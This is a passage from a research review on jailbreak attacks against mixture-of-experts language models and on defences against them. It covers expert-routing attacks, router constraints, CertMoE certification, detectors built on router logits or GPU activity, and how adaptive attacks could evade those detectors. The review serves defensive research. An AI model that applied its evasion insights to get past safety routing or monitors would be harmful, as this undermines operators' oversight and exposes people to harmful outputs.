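This problem also occurs in reinforcement learning, where one program generates the model's answers and another trains the model on them. According to *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes software for such training, small numerical differences between the two programs can change which experts are chosen at any layer and token, even when the weights are identical. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) solves this by recording which experts ran when the answer was generated and making the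 trainer reuse them. A defender cannot do the same for a new jailbreak, because no safe route has been recorded for that text.

Theoretical work also supports this. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) needs an extra assumption about the data to bound how often small changes in the router's parameters change which experts are chosen.

Abrupt switching between experts makes it hard to prove anything about routing, but smooth penalties can still help. Kim and colleagues' penalty prevented most of the loss of refusals, perhaps because many changes of expert have little effect on refusal.

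### Untested routes, shared maps and open weights

Testing every set of experts a router could pick is impossible, but so is testing every prompt on a dense model. The number of sets therefore adds a separate risk mainly when an attacker controls the serving software and can force a set that ordinary text never produces. If an attacker can only send prompts, a defender needs to worry only about the sets that text can produce.

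Knowing which experts are related to safety helps both attackers and defenders. Fei and colleagues measured how often each expert runs on harmful requests, then used this measure to choose which experts their attack should avoid and which a defence should favour. Keeping this information secret does little to protect an open-weight model, since an attacker can compute it. But having the information does not guarantee that an attack will succeed, as the attack on RASA mostly failed even with a list of the retrained experts.

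Anyone who holds the weights can also remove a rule that constrains the router. Dense models have a similar weakness, because fine-tuning can remove their refusals, but deleting a router rule takes no training. An attacker may not need to delete the rule, since RASET often worked even with Kim and colleagues' penalty in place. RASET's success did fall moderately, but Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the penalty limiting how far the experts could change, rather than to safer routing.

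### The cost to specialisation

Experts are useful because they do different things, so forcing harmful-looking text through a few of them may damage the answers. Fei and colleagues masked the 10 per cent of experts that ran most often on ordinary questions. Across six models, average accuracy on five language and reasoning tests fell from 60.3 to 40.3 per cent. The loss ranged from about 4 percentage points in Qwen1.5-MoE to about 32 in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

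However, masking the busiest experts is much harsher than most defences, and Kim and colleagues' penalty had little effect on the fine-tuning task. Safety and specialisation do conflict, but how much depends on how tightly the defence constrains the router and on which model it protects.

### Two defences against Misrouter

Fei and colleagues tested two simple defences against their own prompt attack on Qwen1.5-MoE. One gave extra safety training to experts that seldom ran on harmful requests. The other raised the router logits of experts that often ran on them. A lower routing score again means that the routing is closer to the attacker's target.

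| Defence | ASR, AdvBench | ASR, StrongREJECT | Routing score, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 80.0% | 3.78 |
| Extra training for weak experts | 30.0% | 26.7% | 3.64 |
| Higher scores for strong experts | 44.0% | 41.7% | 6.26 |

Fei and colleagues conclude that neither defence substantially reduces the attack success rate. That understates reductions of 38 to 66 percentage points, but a defence that still lets through a quarter or more of harmful requests is clearly inadequate. They expect both defences to lengthen training or reduce general ability, but they report no measurements of either effect or of over-refusal. If they reused text prepared for the undefended model, an attack adapted to the defences would probably succeed more often.

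Extra training more than halved the attack's success rate even though the routing moved slightly closer to the attacker's target, so the change must have come mainly from what the experts computed. Raising the scores of the strong experts moved the routing far from the target, yet the model still answered more than 40 per cent of the requests. Both results fit better with the view that refusal happens inside the experts than with the view that it depends on routing to the right ones.

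The extra training may also have missed some of the experts that mattered. It targeted the experts that ran least often on harmful requests, whereas the attack favours those that run when the model goes on to give a harmful answer. Sun and colleagues also found drawbacks to training rarely used experts.

### How CertMoE works

Certification tries to replace testing with a proof that no small change to an input can alter the answer. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertMoE*, adapted a method called randomised smoothing to MoE models. Smoothing hides a random fifth of the words, runs the model on many such copies and takes the majority answer. A changed word can affect only the copies in which it is visible. If a text has *n* words, *s* of them stay visible and an attacker changes *d*, the share of copies affected is

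$$\Delta(d) = 1 - \binom{n-d}{s}\bigg/\binom{n}{s}$$

If the leading answer is far enough ahead, the copies affected by an edit cannot overturn it. When each copy shows 16 words of a 20-word sentence, changing one word affects 80 per cent of the copies and changing two affects 97 per cent. The proof can therefore cover only very small edits.

CertMoE adds a step for routing:

1. **Bound the experts.** For each layer, the method estimates $q_e$, the probability that expert *e* is among the *K* most used across a masked copy. It then ranks the experts by $q_e$ and forms a pool of the top *Z*, which is larger than *K*. The top *K* should stay inside the pool after *d* changes if
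$$\min_{e \in \text{top } K} q_e - \max_{j \notin \text{pool}} q_j > 2\beta\,\Delta(d)$$
where β is the highest probability of selecting an expert when a changed word is visible.
2. **Certify the answer.** The router may now choose only from the pool in each layer. If $\pi_c$ is the probability that this smaller network gives answer *c* on a masked copy, its leading answer *y* should survive *d* changes if
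$$\pi_y - \max_{j \neq y}\pi_j > 2\gamma\,\Delta(d)$$
where γ plays the same part for answers as β does for experts.

The certificate covers the largest number of changed words that passes both steps in every layer. For a model with *L* MoE layers, the stated guarantee is

$$P(\text{experts stay in the pools and the answer stays the same}) \geq 1 - L\alpha - \delta$$

Here α is the allowed chance of error in each layer, and δ is the allowed chance of error in the second step. Wang and colleagues set the total to 0.10, which gives 90 per cent confidence.

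### What the certificates cover

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 100 film reviews from SST-2, classified as positive or negative, and 100 news texts from AG News, classified by topic. They report the share of texts that received a certificate, rather than certified accuracy. They then searched for word changes within the certified range that would alter the answer. The table gives the film-review results for RanMASK, an ordinary smoothing method, with and without CertMoE.

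| Model | Certified, RanMASK | Certificates broken | Certified, with CertMoE | Certificates broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 94% | 33% | 64% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 89% | 39% | 44% | 9% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 94% | 36% | 38% | 0% |

CertMoE's certificates are much more reliable in this test, but it issues far fewer of them. Part of the gain may come from certifying only the easiest texts. A fairer comparison would make RanMASK stricter until it certified the same number. The benefit also nearly disappeared on news topics with Qwen1.5-MoE and a different smoothing method, where attacks broke 17.3 per cent of certificates with CertMoE and 17.9 per cent without it.

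Wang and colleagues attribute the broken certificates to routing, because more than half of the tokens in two models changed experts when the input changed. But smoothing treats the model as a black box, so its proof does not require the same experts to run each time. Wang and colleagues also did not test a dense model for comparison. The failures could instead come from β and γ, which must hold for every possible changed text but which the method only estimates by sampling.

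The guarantee has another gap. The first step certifies the experts used most across the whole text, but the router chooses experts separately for each token. A single token could still go to an expert outside the pool, and the smaller network would then differ from the real model.

The results for larger pools support these doubts. When the method required exactly the same top experts, it certified no texts. With a pool of 20 per cent of the experts, the failure rate for Qwen1.5-MoE was the 6 per cent shown in the table, but with a pool of 40 per cent, attacks broke 45 per cent of the certificates. That is about 31 failures in 100 texts, while a valid 90 per cent guarantee should allow about 10 for any pool size.

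Certification roughly doubles RanMASK's running time. Each of the two steps uses 600 masked copies of a text, but ordinary use of the model takes no extra time.

CertMoE certifies a single label against the replacement of a few words, so it does not cover open-ended refusal or realistic jailbreaks, which often add long passages or rewrite the whole request. Wang and colleagues suggest certifying a generated answer one token at a time. Their method adds up error allowances, so 90 per cent confidence over a 200-token answer would leave each token an allowance of only 0.05 per cent. Certifying only the choice between refusing and complying at the first token would be more practical but, like SafeStart, would miss compliance that begins later.

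### Detecting attacks from routing

Routing can also give defenders a warning signal that they can use without changing the router. In *Reading, Not Manipulating*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) built a detector for two MoE models that accept images as well as text. The detector applies a linear classifier to the router logits from every layer at the last token of the prompt to decide whether to refuse. The table gives the average error over five kinds of request, counting both harmful requests answered and harmless ones refused.

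| Defence | Error, Qwen3-VL | Error, Kimi-VL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.6% | 67.8% |
| Best safety prompt | 23.1% | 62.5% |
| Best fine-tuning | 33.1% | 25.0% |
| Best router steering | 32.1% | 67.3% |
| Router-logit detector | 4.4% | 5.4% |

A detector can evidently identify harmful requests from their routing even when changing that routing does little to make the model refuse. The signal is also spread across many experts. A detector using 64 random experts per layer of Qwen3-VL wrongly refused 6.2 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 5.5 per cent for the full detector.

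Dense models do not lack this signal, though. A similar classifier that read Qwen3-VL's final-layer vectors had an error of 5.3 per cent. The mathematics explains why the two are so close. Router logits are a linear function of the vector the router reads, so for any classifier weights *u*,

$$u \cdot (Wx) = (W^{\top}u) \cdot x$$

Any linear detector on one layer's logits is therefore equivalent to a linear detector on that layer's vector. The logits are more compact and the model has already computed them, but they contain no information that the vector lacks.

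The detector also performs poorly on risks left out of its training. When it was trained without examples that pair a harmful image with harmless text, Qwen3-VL answered 83.4 per cent of such requests, almost as many as with no detector. False alarms also lowered Kimi-VL's accuracy on a general test from 43 to 37 per cent.

*RouteScan* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2026) detected harmful prompts without reading the text or the logits, by measuring how much work the GPU did for each expert while the model read a prompt. In four MoE models, a harmful prompt from an unfamiliar collection scored higher than a harmless one at least 91 per cent of the time. For unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak, tested on two of the models, the figure was at least 95 per cent. An outside auditor could use these measurements without seeing users' messages. Attempts to reconstruct medical prompts from the measurements recovered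 no names, dates or other exact details, but the measurements weakly indicated whether a prompt was about cancer.

Outsiders cannot yet do this on commercial services. *Beyond Training* (2026) judges that logging expert activity will soon be technically feasible, but finds no company that offers it to users.

### Detectors as targets

No reported attack has been optimised to evade either of the two routing detectors. Lv and colleagues assume that attackers cannot see the measurements, but someone with the same open-weight model could estimate them. The prompt attacks on routing already optimise text against router scores, so adding a detector's score to the objective would be a small change. An attack could also leave the routing almost normal, as happened when Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues altered internal vectors directly.

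Research on detectors that read other internal signals gives reason for caution. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that attackers can evade such detectors by moving the signs of harm to parts of the network the detectors do not monitor. In *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), an attacker with full knowledge of one detector kept the signal for harmful content below the detector's threshold.

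Adaptive attacks do not always succeed. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) optimised text against a detector on Falcon-Mamba, a model that uses a recurrent update instead of attention. The detector caught all 100 prompts, and the attack success rate was 1 per cent. The same kind of attack weakened a detector on a transformer, the design that most MoE models use.

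### Combining imperfect defences

Defenders can combine layers, so no one layer has to be perfect. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons found no single best defence, and tests combinations of defences that act at different stages. Meng and colleagues likewise present shared-expert training as a fallback for when routing fails.

Detection helps most when a flag does more than block the reply. Suppose each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of getting a harmful answer unnoticed and a 95 per cent chance of raising a flag. If flags only block the reply, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If the first flag suspends the account, the chance falls to about 1 per cent.

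False alarms limit how readily an operator can suspend users for flagged requests. If a single flag led to suspension, a detector that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of harmless requests would suspend half of ordinary users within 14 requests. The operator would therefore need a much higher threshold for flagging, which would miss more attacks. An attacker can also practise on an open-weight copy of the model, where flags have no consequences, and send the hosted service only the text that worked.
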